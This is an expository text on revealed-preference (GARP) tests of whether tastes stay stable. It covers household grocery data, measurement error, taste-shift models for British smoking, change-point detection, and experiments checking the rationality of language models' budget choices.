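Records of individual households avoid the problem of averages. Echenique and colleagues followed the food purchases of 494 households at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city from June 1991 to June 1993, and grouped the purchases into 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 (80%) violated GARP.

Most of the violations were small. The median number of conflicting pairs was 2 out of 325 possible pairs of periods. The money pump index averaged about 6% of food spending, or about $12.80 of the average monthly bill of $213.

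Echenique and colleagues attribute the violations to price errors. They used shelf prices, but shoppers paid a different price in 14% of transactions, mainly because of coupons. The discounts had a standard deviation of about 1.1 cents per unit. If the price errors were that large, none of the violations was big enough to reject a stable utility at the 5% level. Echenique and colleagues had to assume errors a fifth as large to reject it for about 5% of the violations. This is fairly reassuring for a stable utility, even though the test tends to reject too rarely.

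Echenique and colleagues also looked for a change in taste where one seemed likely. If people like ice cream more in summer, their summer purchases should conflict with their winter ones more than purchases from two cooler seasons conflict with each other. Instead, conflicts were smaller between summer and winter, where the index averaged 1.52%, than between winter and spring, where it averaged 2.16%. Conflicts between other periods showed no systematic pattern over time. But the researchers cite evidence that shops tend to lower the price of a food when demand for it peaks. If ice cream is cheaper in summer, a stable utility can explain the extra purchases, so a real seasonal change in taste may cause no violation.

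When Echenique and colleagues simulated shoppers who spread their money at random over the same budgets, only three or four of the 494 violated GARP. Real households failed about a hundred times as often, but this doesn't mean they were less consistent than chance in any ordinary sense. Random choices among many goods rarely violate GARP, whereas a household that buys only a few brands each month has many more opportunities to contradict itself. The random benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the test's power to detect a change in that household's tastes.

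### How much can measurement error explain?

GARP treats every recorded price and quantity as exact, so a household with stable tastes can fail the test because of a recording error. In 1985 Varian proposed finding the smallest corrections to the quantities that would make the data pass. If the true purchases satisfy GARP, correcting the actual errors would make the data pass, so the smallest corrections can't be larger than those errors. An economist who knows the usual size of the errors can therefore reject a stable utility when even the smallest corrections are implausibly large.

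In the base example, the smallest corrections change (2, 4) to (1.8, 3.6) and (4, 2) to (4.2, 2.4). Both bundles then cost 9 at period 1 prices, and a slight further change in the same direction makes the second unaffordable in that period, which removes the conflict. The four corrections have squares that sum to 0.4. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the sum of their squares exceeds 9.49σ² only 5% of the time. The test therefore rejects a stable utility if σ is below about 0.21 units, but errors could explain the conflict if σ is larger.

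Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, object that economists rarely know the distribution of the errors. Their test needs only an assumption about the average error. For household surveys, they assume that errors in total reported spending average out to zero across households, even if people routinely overstate some categories and understate others. They then check whether any set of corrections can make every household's purchases fit the theory while keeping the average error in total spending at zero. If the households all need corrections in the same direction, the test rejects the theory.

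Aguiar and Kashaev tested the same life-cycle model as the tobacco studies, using a Spanish survey that followed 185 single people and 2,004 couples for four quarters each between 1985 and 1997. An exact test rejected the model for 84.3% of the single people. But it also rejected the model in 79.4% of cases in a simulation where every household obeyed the model and the only errors were in the records, so a rejection rate of around 80% may provide almost no evidence about tastes.

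When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed for errors, they could not reject the model for single people (the p-value was 0.166). A p-value is the probability of a result at least this unfavourable to the hypothesis if the hypothesis is true, and economists usually reject a hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05. Their result relies on the assumption about average spending, which they support with Danish and Swedish evidence because nobody had checked the Spanish spending reports against other records.

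They did reject the model for couples, and they suggest that the inconsistency arises from combining two people's preferences. Their test did not reject a model in which each partner has separate preferences. If they are right, a household can fail a pooled test even though neither partner's tastes have changed, for instance because one of them gained more say over the shopping.

The kind of error matters as much as its size. Aguiar and Kashaev also reanalysed a laboratory experiment by Ahn and colleagues (2014), in which people picked points on budgets drawn on a screen. Most participants failed the exact GARP check. The same choices are compatible with a stable utility if participants misread the prices, with errors that average out to zero. If they read the prices correctly but their hands slipped when they chose a point, the test strongly rejects a stable utility.

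### Surveys that interview different people each year

Many long-running surveys never interview the same household twice, so economists cannot pool one household's choices over time. They have to test instead whether preferences are stable in the population as a whole.

Blundell, Browning and Crawford (2003) tested preference stability with the British Family Expenditure Survey by applying revealed preference conditions to their estimated curves for average purchases. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, describe this as roughly a test of a representative consumer. Even if every consumer has stable preferences, their average purchases may not match the choices of a single consumer with stable preferences, so a violation could come from averaging rather than from changing tastes.

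Kitamura and Stoye test a random utility model, in which households may have any mixture of utility functions as long as the mixture stays the same from year to year. Suppose prices are (1, 2) and then (2, 1), as in the base example, and every household has an income of 10. In period 1, 60% of households spend less than a third of their income on the first good, and in period 2, 50% spend more than two thirds on it. These choices conflict, as in the base example, so no household with a fixed utility can make both. Under a fixed mixture, the two groups therefore can't overlap, and their shares can total at most 100%. Here they total 110%, so no fixed mixture of utilities fits.

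If the shares add up to 100% or less, the data pass the random utility test, even if everyone's tastes have changed. Suppose half the households spend 20% of their income on the first good and the other half spend 80%, and the two halves swap tastes between the periods. The survey data contain the same mixture both times, so they pass. Records that followed each household would show a GARP violation for everyone who went from 20% to 80%.

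Kitamura and Stoye used data from the same British survey for 1975 to 1999, restricted to households with a car and at least one child, which gave them 26,341 observations. They divided spending into three, four or five groups of goods and tested every block of seven consecutive years. With three groups, they also tested blocks of eight years. The estimated choices usually failed to fit any fixed mixture exactly, but the deviations were never statistically significant, with a lowest p-value of 0.13.

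Sampling error seems to explain why there are so many small failures. When two years' prices are similar, the two shares whose sum must not exceed 100% can add up to just under that in the population, and the estimated sum is then often just above it. For one pair of years in the 1984–1991 block, the estimated sum was 100.6%. Similar prices also make the test less able to detect a real change, although Kitamura and Stoye report reasonable power in simulations. The test assumes that every year's sample comes from the same population, which they acknowledge is not strictly true because the population changes slowly.

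The test also needs many households with the same total spending, but real households spend different amounts. Kitamura and Stoye therefore had to estimate the mixture of purchases at each year's median spending. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2021), in *Revealed Price Preference*, avoid this step by testing a different theory, in which people also decide how much to spend on the goods being studied and dislike spending because it leaves less for everything else. Under this theory, if last month's basket would be cheaper at this month's prices, the consumer must be better off with this month's prices. The theory fails if such comparisons form a cycle and at least one of them is strict.

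One of their examples shows that GARP doesn't test changes in total spending. A consumer buys (4, 0) at prices (2, 1), and later buys (0, 1) at prices (1, 2). These choices satisfy GARP, because the first bundle would have cost 4 in the second period, when the consumer spent only 2. But each bundle would have been cheaper at the other period's prices, so each set of prices appears better than the other. GARP takes the fall in spending from 8 to 2 as given. Under the theory of Deb and colleagues, fixed preferences must also explain that fall, and no such preferences fit these choices. In the meat dispute, people who lost interest in all meat but still ranked beef against chicken as before would likewise have passed a GARP test on meat alone.

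### Do single people keep their tastes in a couple?

Economists can also compare people before and after an event that might change their tastes, such as moving in with a partner. Many household studies use single people's purchases to infer what each partner in a couple wants, which assumes that living together doesn't change their tastes. *It's complicated* (Hubner, 2026) tests that assumption without tracking anyone as they enter or leave a relationship.

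The test compares a couple's purchases with those of a single man and a single woman, treating the singles' preferences as the partners' own. Suppose the single man's choices show that he prefers bundle B to bundle A, and the single woman's show that she prefers C to A. If the couple bought A when it could have afforded B and C together, it passed up a purchase that would have suited both partners better, which they would not do if they had those preferences and shared their money efficiently. Hubner then checks whether the observed mix of couples, single men and single women could come entirely from combinations of the three without such a contradiction.

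| Survey | Goods | Couples | Single people | p-values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, one set of three years | clothing, food and drink, recreation | 605 | 463 | 0.000 |
| Russia, ten sets of three years | dairy, bread, meat | 252–328 | 212–308 | 0.002–0.176 |
| Spain, ten sets of three quarters | clothing, eating out, non-durables | 93–154 | 4–15 | 0.004–0.498 |

Hubner concludes that preferences are not stable between singles and couples. The Dutch evidence for this is strong, but in Russia only two of the ten p-values are below 0.05, perhaps because prices changed little over consecutive years. Four of the Spanish p-values are below 0.05, but each Spanish sample has at most 15 single people, so some kinds of preference may be missing by chance, which makes rejecting stability more likely. The results also become more mixed for goods that couples share, such as housing, and when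 Hubner allows total spending to depend on tastes.

For the single people in the same data, an ordinary test pooled each person's three purchases. In the Dutch sample, 83 of the 463 singles violated GARP over the three years. In each of the Russian samples, no more than five did. These counts don't allow for measurement error, so we can't tell from them how many of the Dutch singles had changed their tastes.

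Even the strong Dutch rejection doesn't show that living with a partner changes people's preferences. The test compares partnered people with a separate group of single people, and requires every kind of preference found in the first group to be common enough in the second. If people who care a lot about recreation are more likely to stay single, the groups will differ even if nobody's tastes have changed. Hubner partly addresses this by comparing people of similar age and education. He still rejects stability in the Dutch data for all three age groups without a college education, but among college graduates only for those aged 40 to 60. Age and education can't capture every taste that affects who finds a partner, so settling the question would require records of the same people before and after they moved in together.

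## How much must tastes have changed, and when?

When a pooled test fails, economists still don't know how much tastes would have to change to explain the choices, in which direction, or when. Blundell lists this limitation as one of two main criticisms of revealed preference in practice. In the meat dispute, Sakong and Hayes estimated the size of the change by adding an assumption about how purchases respond to spending. Later researchers put the taste change directly into the Afriat inequalities, in one case to estimate its size and in another to date it.

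### A fixed utility plus a shift

Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, write the chooser's utility in period t as

v(x) + αₜ·x.

The base utility v is the same in every period. The list αₜ has one number for each good, which raises or lowers that good's marginal utility. If the number for coffee goes up by 1, every cup brings 1 more unit of utility than before, however much coffee the chooser already drinks.

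With a separate shift for every good in every period, this model could explain any choices at all. Adams and colleagues therefore let tastes change for only one good, which the economist picks because of outside evidence. αₜ is then a single number. If qₜ is the quantity of that good bought in period t, the Afriat inequalities become

vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) − αₜ(qₛ − qₜ).

One more condition, that αₜ is at most λₜ times the good's price, ensures that more of the good never lowers the base utility. If every αₜ is zero, the conditions reduce to the ordinary Afriat inequalities. As in Afriat's theorem, any numbers that satisfy the conditions provide a utility that fits the data, in this case a base utility plus a series of shifts.

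The size of αₜ means little by itself because the units of utility are arbitrary. Dividing it by λₜ, the marginal utility of income, converts it into money. The result, αₜ/λₜ, is called the taste wedge. It is the change in what the chooser would pay for one more unit of the good. Subtracting the wedge from the market price gives a virtual price. A chooser whose tastes have shifted buys the bundle that someone with the base utility would buy at the virtual price, given just enough money to buy that bundle.

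Suppose a pack of cigarettes costs 5 and a health campaign lowers a smoker's willingness to pay by 2. The wedge is −2, so the smoker behaves like someone with the old tastes who faces a price of 7. Adams and colleagues compare such a campaign to a tax. If the smoker's willingness to pay fell by more than 5, someone would have to pay the smoker to keep smoking as much as before.

### The smallest shift that fits

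In the base example, the chooser bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) in period 1 and (4, 2) at prices (2, 1) in period 2. If period 1 tastes are the base and only the taste for the first good changes, a wedge of w in period 2 makes that good's virtual price 2 − w. At that price, (4, 2) costs 10 − 4w and (2, 4) costs 8 − 2w. The conflict disappears once (2, 4) costs more than (4, 2), which happens when w is above 1. So the chooser's willingness to pay for the first good must have risen by more than half its market price.

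A fall in the taste for the second good would explain the purchases equally well, because a rise in its virtual price from 1 to more than 2 would change the ratio of the two prices in the same way. With two goods, the choices can't show whether the chooser came to like one more or the other less.

With many periods, many different series of taste shifts fit the data. Adams and colleagues choose the series with the smallest sum of squared α's, using a quadratic programme to find v's, λ's and α's that satisfy all the inequalities. They fix v₁ and λ₁ at arbitrary values, since otherwise the α's could be made as small as desired by shrinking all the numbers together. They also set α₁ to zero, so the other α's measure shifts relative to tastes in period 1.

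The smallest α doesn't always give the smallest wedge. With v₁ = 0 and λ₁ = 1, the inequalities for the base example are v₂ ≤ −2 and 0 ≤ v₂ − 2λ₂ + 2α₂, and α₂ can be at most 2λ₂. The table shows three solutions.

| | λ₂ | α₂ | Taste wedge | Virtual price of the first good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest α | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A solution with a smaller wedge | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Base utility x₁^0.2 · x₂^0.8 | 2.64 | 4.95 | 1.875 | 0.125 |

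If the last row is true, the programme's α of 2 is a correct lower bound on the real shift of 4.95, but the corresponding wedge of 2 is larger than the real wedge of 1.875. A wedge calculated from the smallest α's is therefore not a lower bound on the change in willingness to pay. This matters because Adams and colleagues report their results as wedges.

Even for α, the minimum can be far below the true value. It is zero whenever the data satisfy GARP, as they do for the Cobb–Douglas chooser, even though that chooser's spending share on the first good fell from 0.8 to 0.2. With several periods, the bound applies to the sum of the squared shifts, and the true shift in any one period may be smaller than the one the programme computes. The bound also assumes that tastes changed only for the chosen good, that the change was linear, and that the records contain no errors.

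### Why a single good can explain everything

Adams and colleagues prove that letting tastes change for only one good can explain almost any set of choices, even though the chooser's trade-off between any two other goods has to stay the same. If the chooser bought a different amount of that good in every period, shifts in the taste for it alone can rationalize the data, whatever else the chooser bought.

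The good for which tastes change can be unrelated to the choices that conflict. An economist could explain a switch from beef to chicken by large swings in the shopper's taste for salt, as long as the shopper never bought exactly the same amount of salt twice.

The proof builds on Varian (1988), in *Revealed Preference with a Subset of Goods*, which deals with a good whose quantities are known but whose prices are missing. Varian fills in prices so high that spending on this good outweighs every other difference between bundles. One bundle is then directly revealed preferred to another exactly when it contains more of the good. A ranking by quantity can't contain a cycle, so the data satisfy GARP. A taste shift has the same effect as a missing price because it lets the economist choose the virtual price. (The same paper covers missing quantities. Van Bruggen (2016), in *A Comment on Revealed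 Preference with a Subset of Goods*, shows that Varian's proof of that part was wrong and gives a correct one, but the result for missing prices is unaffected.)

The argument doesn't work for periods in which the chooser bought the same amount of the good. If someone bought no tobacco in three of the years, a changing taste for tobacco can't explain a conflict among those years, so the other purchases in them must satisfy GARP by themselves.

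Varian also shows that limiting how much the chooser could have spent on the good with the missing price makes the theory testable again. His example has the same prices as the base example and half the quantities. The chooser buys (1, 2) in period 1 and (2, 1) in period 2, spending 5 each time when the other bundle cost 4. The chooser also buys one unit of a third good in period 1 and two units in period 2. In period 2, the chosen bundle costs more than the other whatever the third good's price, because it contains more of that good. In period 1, a price of r removes the conflict if 5 + r is less than 4 + 2r, so r must be above 1. If the economist knows that the chooser spent less than 1 on the third good in period 1, no single utility fits the choices.

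The same calculation helps judge whether changing tastes are a plausible explanation. Suppose the third good is salt, with an actual price of 0.10. If period 2 tastes are the base, a changing taste for salt can explain these purchases only if the wedge in period 1 was below −0.90, which is more than nine times the price of salt in size. Some wedge will always fit, by the theorem, but an economist can still reject this one as absurd. Varian suggested using the smallest spending that removes all the conflicts as an index of how important an omitted factor would have to be.

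Even a plausible wedge may have a cause other than a change in taste. *A Nonparametric Revealed Preference Approach to Measuring the Value of Environmental Quality* (2018) uses the same kind of minimal adjustment to measure changes in quality. If a lake becomes cleaner, people may pay more to visit it even though they care about clean water no more than before. Greater skill in using a good, which Stigler and Becker would call consumption capital, could produce the same wedge.

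### British smokers, 1980–2000

Adams and colleagues applied their method to tobacco in Britain, where they had good reason to expect tastes to change because people were learning more about the harm it does. Tobacco also became more expensive relative to other everyday goods over the two decades they studied, so they asked whether the price rise alone could explain the fall in smoking.

They used the Family Expenditure Survey for every second year from 1980 to 2000 and selected people who were between 25 and 35 in 1980. They compared those who had left school by 15, then the legal minimum, with those who had stayed longer. The two goods were tobacco and all other non-durables. The two-year gaps were meant to weaken the effect of habits, which the model leaves out.

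Because the survey covers different households each year, Adams and colleagues followed positions in a ranking instead of individual smokers. Within each education group, they ranked people by tobacco's share of their spending and used the 55th, 65th and 75th percentiles to represent light, moderate and heavy smokers. They then estimated what a smoker at each percentile would have bought on a sequential maximum power path that began at the education group's median spending in 1980.

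| Estimated share of spending on tobacco | Left school by 15: 1980 | Left school by 15: 2000 | Stayed longer: 1980 | Stayed longer: 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

The labels "light" and "heavy" describe a person's rank within an education group. In 1980, a "heavy" smoker with more education devoted about the same share of their spending to tobacco as a "light" smoker with less education.

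Adams and colleagues treat a percentile as if it were a person, which requires them to assume that changes in taste never alter the order of people within an education group who face the same prices and have the same budget. They call this assumption, known as rank invariance, "strong but not incredible", and argue that anti-smoking campaigns were not usually targeted in a way that would reorder people. But quitting can easily reorder them. If a heavy smoker quits while a moderate smoker carries on, the heavy smoker drops below the moderate one, and a different person is then at the 75th percentile.

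Every group needed some taste shift in the quadratic programme, and Adams and colleagues conclude that higher prices alone could not explain any group's fall in smoking. To allow for sampling error, they redrew the survey households at random 1,000 times and re-estimated each wedge to get a 95% confidence interval. Among light and moderate smokers, the shift away from tobacco was larger for people with more education, and the intervals for the two education groups did not overlap.

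Among heavy smokers, the intervals for the two education groups did overlap. In several years, the wedge for heavy smokers with less education was not significantly different from zero. Adams and colleagues suggest that the taste for tobacco is more persistent among heavy smokers because nicotine addiction is partly genetic. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence that education makes no difference, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap a little.

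Smoking may also depend on drinking, so Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis with each education group split into lighter and heavier drinkers. They left out light smokers, because lighter drinkers with more education would have bought no tobacco in most years. Willingness to pay for tobacco still generally shifted less in the less educated groups, but the difference was statistically significant only for moderate smokers who were lighter drinkers. Among heavy smokers who were also heavier drinkers, it hardly changed, whatever their education.

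Surveys of health beliefs show a similar difference between the education groups. Between 1984 and 1996, the share of people who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 45.2% to 83.3% among the more educated and from 39.8% to 72.4% among the less educated. Adams and colleagues see this as a hint that information changed people's tastes, and leave a formal test to later work. But the taste wedge can't separate a change in taste from a change in what smokers know about heart disease.

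### Changing tastes or different people?

To compare the six groups on one scale, Adams and colleagues assumed that everyone has the same base utility and set the 1980 shift for heavy smokers with less education to zero. Every other shift is therefore relative to that group's tastes in 1980, and combines how much a group already differed in 1980 with how much its tastes changed afterwards.

When the confidence intervals of two groups don't overlap, their wedges differ in level, which could happen even if neither group's tastes ever changed. Subtracting each group's 1980 wedge doesn't fully solve this problem, because a constant difference in taste can produce a growing wedge.

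Suppose the base utility is Cobb–Douglas with 10% of spending on tobacco, and a second group always spends 2%. If tobacco's price relative to other goods is p, the second group's wedge is about −4.4p. When p rises from 1 to 1.5, the wedge falls from −4.4 to −6.7. The second group seems to be losing its taste for tobacco, although its utility function has not changed.

Smoking can fall while prices rise without any change in tastes. On a maximum power path with two goods, two consecutive purchases conflict only if the quantity of tobacco and its relative price move in the same direction. If the relative price rises and a group buys less tobacco at every step, the group's own purchases satisfy GARP and require no taste shift. The shifts in the study must therefore come from years when price and quantity moved together, or from comparisons between groups. Running the programme separately for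 each group would isolate the changes over time, but the sizes of the shifts would not be comparable across groups.

The study is therefore better evidence that the groups valued tobacco differently than it is of how much their tastes changed. A change in taste is still a reasonable explanation for some of the decline. Moderate smokers with more education cut their tobacco spending from 3.6% of their budget to 0.6%. If their tastes were stable, a price rise could cause such a fall only if their demand was very sensitive to price, and Stigler and Becker would expect demand for a harmful addictive good to be insensitive to price. But this argument depends on an assumption about how people respond to prices that isn't part of GARP.

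### Searching for the date of a change

Aprem and Krishnamurthy (2016), in *Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media*, adapt the model of Adams and colleagues to a chooser whose tastes change once, on an unknown date τ. Utility is v(x) before τ and v(x) + α·x from then on, where α is a fixed vector with one positive number for each good.

For every date t before τ, the ordinary Afriat inequalities apply. For every date t from τ onwards, the inequality is

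vₛ ≤ vₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) − α·(xₛ − xₜ).

In both cases, s can be any date in the record, so the same base utility must fit the choices before and after the change.

This model allows only one shift, so it can fail on data that the model with a shift in every period would fit. The choices before τ must satisfy GARP among themselves, and so must the choices after it. If a chooser alternates between the two purchases of the base example for four periods, the model fails, because any τ leaves both purchases together on at least one side.

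Real records contain errors, so the inequalities may have no exact solution for any date. Aprem and Krishnamurthy then search for the date that comes closest:

1. Choose a possible date for the change.
2. Use linear programming to find the smallest number Φ that, when added to the right-hand side of every Afriat inequality, gives the system a solution.
3. Repeat this for every possible date, and pick the date with the smallest Φ.

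The λ's need a lower limit, such as 1, because without one, shrinking all the unknowns together would bring Φ close to zero for every date.

If the records are exact and the model is right, Φ is zero at the true date, but it can also be zero at other dates. Suppose the chooser in the base example made another purchase between the two, buying one unit of each good at prices (1, 1) with an income of 2. Neither of the other bundles was affordable then, so the new purchase conflicts with neither of the original ones. The method therefore can't determine whether tastes changed before or after it. A careful report would list every date that fits about equally well.

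Aprem and Krishnamurthy compare their method with CUSUM, a standard way to detect a sudden change in a stream of data. On each date, CUSUM calculates how much more likely the observed choice is under the new utility than under the old one, and adds the logarithm of that ratio to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it would become negative, and CUSUM signals a change when the total passes a threshold. The version they use requires both utility functions to be specified in advance, so only the date of the change is unknown.

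The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of a chooser with the base utility x₁^0.6 · x₂^0.4, whose tastes changed at observation 26. They judged the two methods' performance comparable, given how much less their own method assumes. The result is promising, but it comes from one utility function, one size of shift and one noise level, in simulations built so that the model was true.

### A change in the Yahoo! Buzz Game

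Aprem and Krishnamurthy used real data from a fantasy stock market that Yahoo! and the publisher O'Reilly Media ran in 2005. Players traded stocks in competing technologies and could see how often people searched for each technology on Yahoo!. For the wireless technology market, Aprem and Krishnamurthy treated the daily search scores of WiFi and WiMAX as prices and the average trading prices of the two stocks as quantities.

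The data satisfied GARP from 1 to 17 April but not over the full period from 1 to 29 April. Aprem and Krishnamurthy's method dated the change to 18 April, with a smallest α of 0 for WiFi and 5.9 for WiMAX. They link this shift towards WiMAX to Intel's announcement of a WiMAX chip. In the caption to their chart, however, they attribute the same change to a new WiFi product and mention a sudden peak of interest in WiFi.

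The larger problem is that these data don't describe a consumer with a budget. According to Chen, Pennock and Kasturi's *An Empirical Study of Dynamic Pari-mutuel Markets*, a stock's search score was its percentage of all searches in its market over the previous seven days, and this score determined how much the stock paid out. A higher score therefore made a stock more valuable to own, unlike a higher price, which makes a good more expensive to buy.

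Nobody chose the trading prices, either. A formula set them from the number of shares that all the traders held, so that the squares of the prices in each market always added up to the same total. Many of the trades involved no preferences. Between April and July, 100 robots that traded at random made almost nine-tenths of the trades, averaging 8,782 each, while 4,819 people averaged 22.

With such a formula, GARP can hold or fail for reasons unrelated to utility. In a hypothetical market with two stocks, traders do nothing but forecast the search scores, and their forecasts are perfect. Under the rules Chen and colleagues describe, each stock's squared price is then proportional to its score. The table shows the "cost" of each day's bundle at each day's scores, using scores as prices and trading prices as quantities, as Aprem and Krishnamurthy do.

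| | (7.75, 6.32) | (8.06, 5.92) | (9.75, 2.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1, scores (60, 40) | 718 (observed) | 720 | 674 |
| Day 2, scores (65, 35) | 725 | 731 (observed) | 712 |
| Day 3, scores (95, 5) | 767 | 795 | 937 (observed) |

The data from the first two days satisfy GARP. The third day's data conflict with both, although the traders did the same thing every day and only the searches changed. A sudden jump in searches can therefore look like a change in utility.

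The data also begin at an unusual time. The game had paused after players exploited a flaw in its original pricing formula, which sent all the stock prices in some markets towards zero. It reopened with a new formula on 1 April, the first day of the data. The estimated date matches a news event, but the peak in WiFi searches around 18 April is visible in the raw scores without any model of utility.

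## Do language models' choices fit a single utility?

The Buzz Game data had no budget and no single chooser. An experiment on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues, can have both. The researcher writes prices and an income into the prompt, and the model replies with a bundle. Such experiments are easy to repeat, and the researcher can make the budgets cross as often as necessary. But the researcher can't control how the model reads the prompt, which makes both passes and failures harder to interpret.

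### Writing a budget into a prompt

In 2023, Yiting Chen and three co-authors ran an early experiment of this kind, described in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They told GPT-3.5-Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, to act as a human decision maker and give the solutions it liked most. In each round, it divided 100 points between two goods. For example, if a point buys 2 units of the first good or half a unit of the second, the prices are 0.5 and 2 points per unit. Spending 60 points on the first good and 40 on the second then buys the bundle (120, 20).

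Each dataset for the GARP check consisted of 25 rounds with randomly drawn prices. The researchers used four pairs of goods: payoffs from two risky assets, payments today and in a month, payments to oneself and to a stranger, and amounts of meat and tomatoes. They ran the 25 rounds 100 times for each pair, for a total of 10,000 choices.

The researcher also has to set the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. A language model gives a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The chance of token i is proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where zᵢ is its logit and T is the temperature. Suppose the logit of "A" is 0.1 higher than that of "B", and every other token has a negligible chance. At a temperature of 1, the model picks A about 52% of the time. As the temperature approaches zero, it picks A every time, so a near-tie looks like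 a firm preference. The 2023 experiment used a temperature of zero. Raising it to 0.5 or 1 hardly changed the CCEI, but up to 9.8% of the answers were then unusable.

Researchers must also decide whether the rounds share a conversation. They can put all 25 rounds in one prompt, ask them one at a time in the same conversation, or start a new conversation for each round. If earlier answers remain in the context, the model can stay consistent by copying their pattern. A pass then shows that the model's choices are consistent within one conversation, but not that it would choose the same way in a new one.

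### GPT-3.5 and a rule that always passes

| | Risky assets | Now or later | Self or stranger | Meat or tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 runs with no violation, out of 100 | 95 | 89 | 81 | 92 |
| GPT-3.5, average CCEI | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Human subjects, average CCEI | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, reworded prices | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, menu of 11 options | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

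GPT-3.5 scored higher than the human subjects in every domain, on budgets where random choosers almost always fail.

Even choices that aren't random may not reflect a real taste. The utility functions fitted to GPT-3.5's choices were nearly identical in all four domains. Each was close to √x₁ + √x₂, with exponents between 0.47 and 0.52 and almost equal weights on the two goods. For the human subjects, the exponents ranged from 0.33 to 0.98.

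Maximizing √x₁ + √x₂ means dividing the points in proportion to how many units a point buys. If a point buys 2 units of one good or half a unit of the other, the first good gets 80 points and the second gets 20. A model could apply this rule to the two numbers in the prompt without considering what the goods were, and it would pass GARP every time. The estimates don't prove that GPT-3.5 did this, but they make it a serious possibility.

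The results with reworded prices support the same conclusion. The researchers replaced "1 point = X units" with "Y points = 1 unit", which leaves the budget unchanged. If a model divides its points in proportion to the new numbers, it buys equal quantities of both goods whatever they cost. Consistent with this, the correlation between relative quantities and relative prices went from almost −1 to about −0.1 in the two domains about risk and time.

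The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split" for the reworded prices and "all or nothing" for the menus. But a model that always split equally, or always put everything on the same good, would satisfy GARP, so the low scores mean GPT-3.5 didn't consistently follow any such rule.

A chooser with a fixed utility can also fail the test by misreading prices. Suppose it maximizes x₁^(2/3) + x₂^(2/3) but reads a price of 2 points per unit as 2 units per point, and divides its money accordingly. It then makes the same purchases as in the base example, (2, 4) and (4, 2), with a CCEI of 0.8.

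### Four models in 2025

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated two of the tasks with four newer models. They ran 100 simulations of 25 rounds for each, at the models' default temperatures. The table gives the average CCEI for risky assets and then for payments to oneself and another person.

| | Running conversation | All 25 rounds in one prompt | Menus of 21 options |
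|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000 / 0.994 | 0.999 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000 / 0.999 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 0.994 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.953 / 0.968 | 0.841 / 0.756 | 0.853 / 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.980 / 0.994 | 0.739 / 0.889 | 0.902 / 0.916 |

In the running conversation, all four models scored significantly higher than simulated random choosers. The two large models also kept their scores when the format changed. GPT-4o's near-perfect results on the menus show that a menu of 21 options doesn't by itself force a chooser into violations. The two small models made inconsistent choices that the large ones avoided.

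Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest that a single prompt gives small models less room to reason step by step. Lack of memory is a less likely cause, since a model that writes 25 answers in one reply can still see its earlier ones. Neither format therefore shows whether choices made in 25 separate conversations would fit one utility.

### Putting prices on moral views

The same method works for opinions. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, had 39 models rate five statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was that withholding the truth is acceptable if it prevents emotional harm. In each of 160 rounds, the five answers had to satisfy a constraint such as

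2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12.

Agreeing with the first statement here uses twice as much of the budget as agreeing with any other. More agreement isn't always better, so in many rounds some answers counted down from 5 instead of up from 0. This gave the models trade-offs in every direction.

For each model, Seror simulated 1,000 random choosers on the same menus and compared their CCEIs with the model's. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95% of their random choosers, and two of those seven scored higher than 99%. Only about two models would pass the 95% mark by chance, so the result is unlikely to be pure luck. Most of the models did not clearly outperform random choice. Several always picked "Option 1", which amounts to choosing at random because the options came in random order.

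Even the seven successful models fall far short of fitting a single utility. The lowest CCEI among them was 0.333, which means that model's conflicts disappear only if we ignore every alternative that would have cost more than 4 out of a budget of 12.

The test's design may explain some of this. A constraint like the one above has 521 whole-number solutions, but each menu offered only 100 of them. The GARP check counts every other answer that met the constraint as rejected, even those that weren't on the menu, so a model with perfectly stable views could fail. Simulating such a model on the same menus would show how high a score it could reach, which would be a fairer standard than 1.

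Seror also estimated each model's ideal answers, which for the seven successful models lay between 2.2 and 3.06, near the middle of the scale. This is weak evidence of moderate views, because random picks under the same constraints would average between about 2.1 and 2.9. One of the seven, Llama 3.2 1B, had answered 0 to every question when there was no constraint.

### Ranking outcomes without a budget

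Many studies of language models' preferences use no budgets at all. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often each outcome won. They then fitted a model in which the utility of outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ_x with variance σ_x², so that x beats y with probability

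Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 apart and both variances are 0.5, x wins about 84% of the time.

The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. Flipping a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns are cycles.

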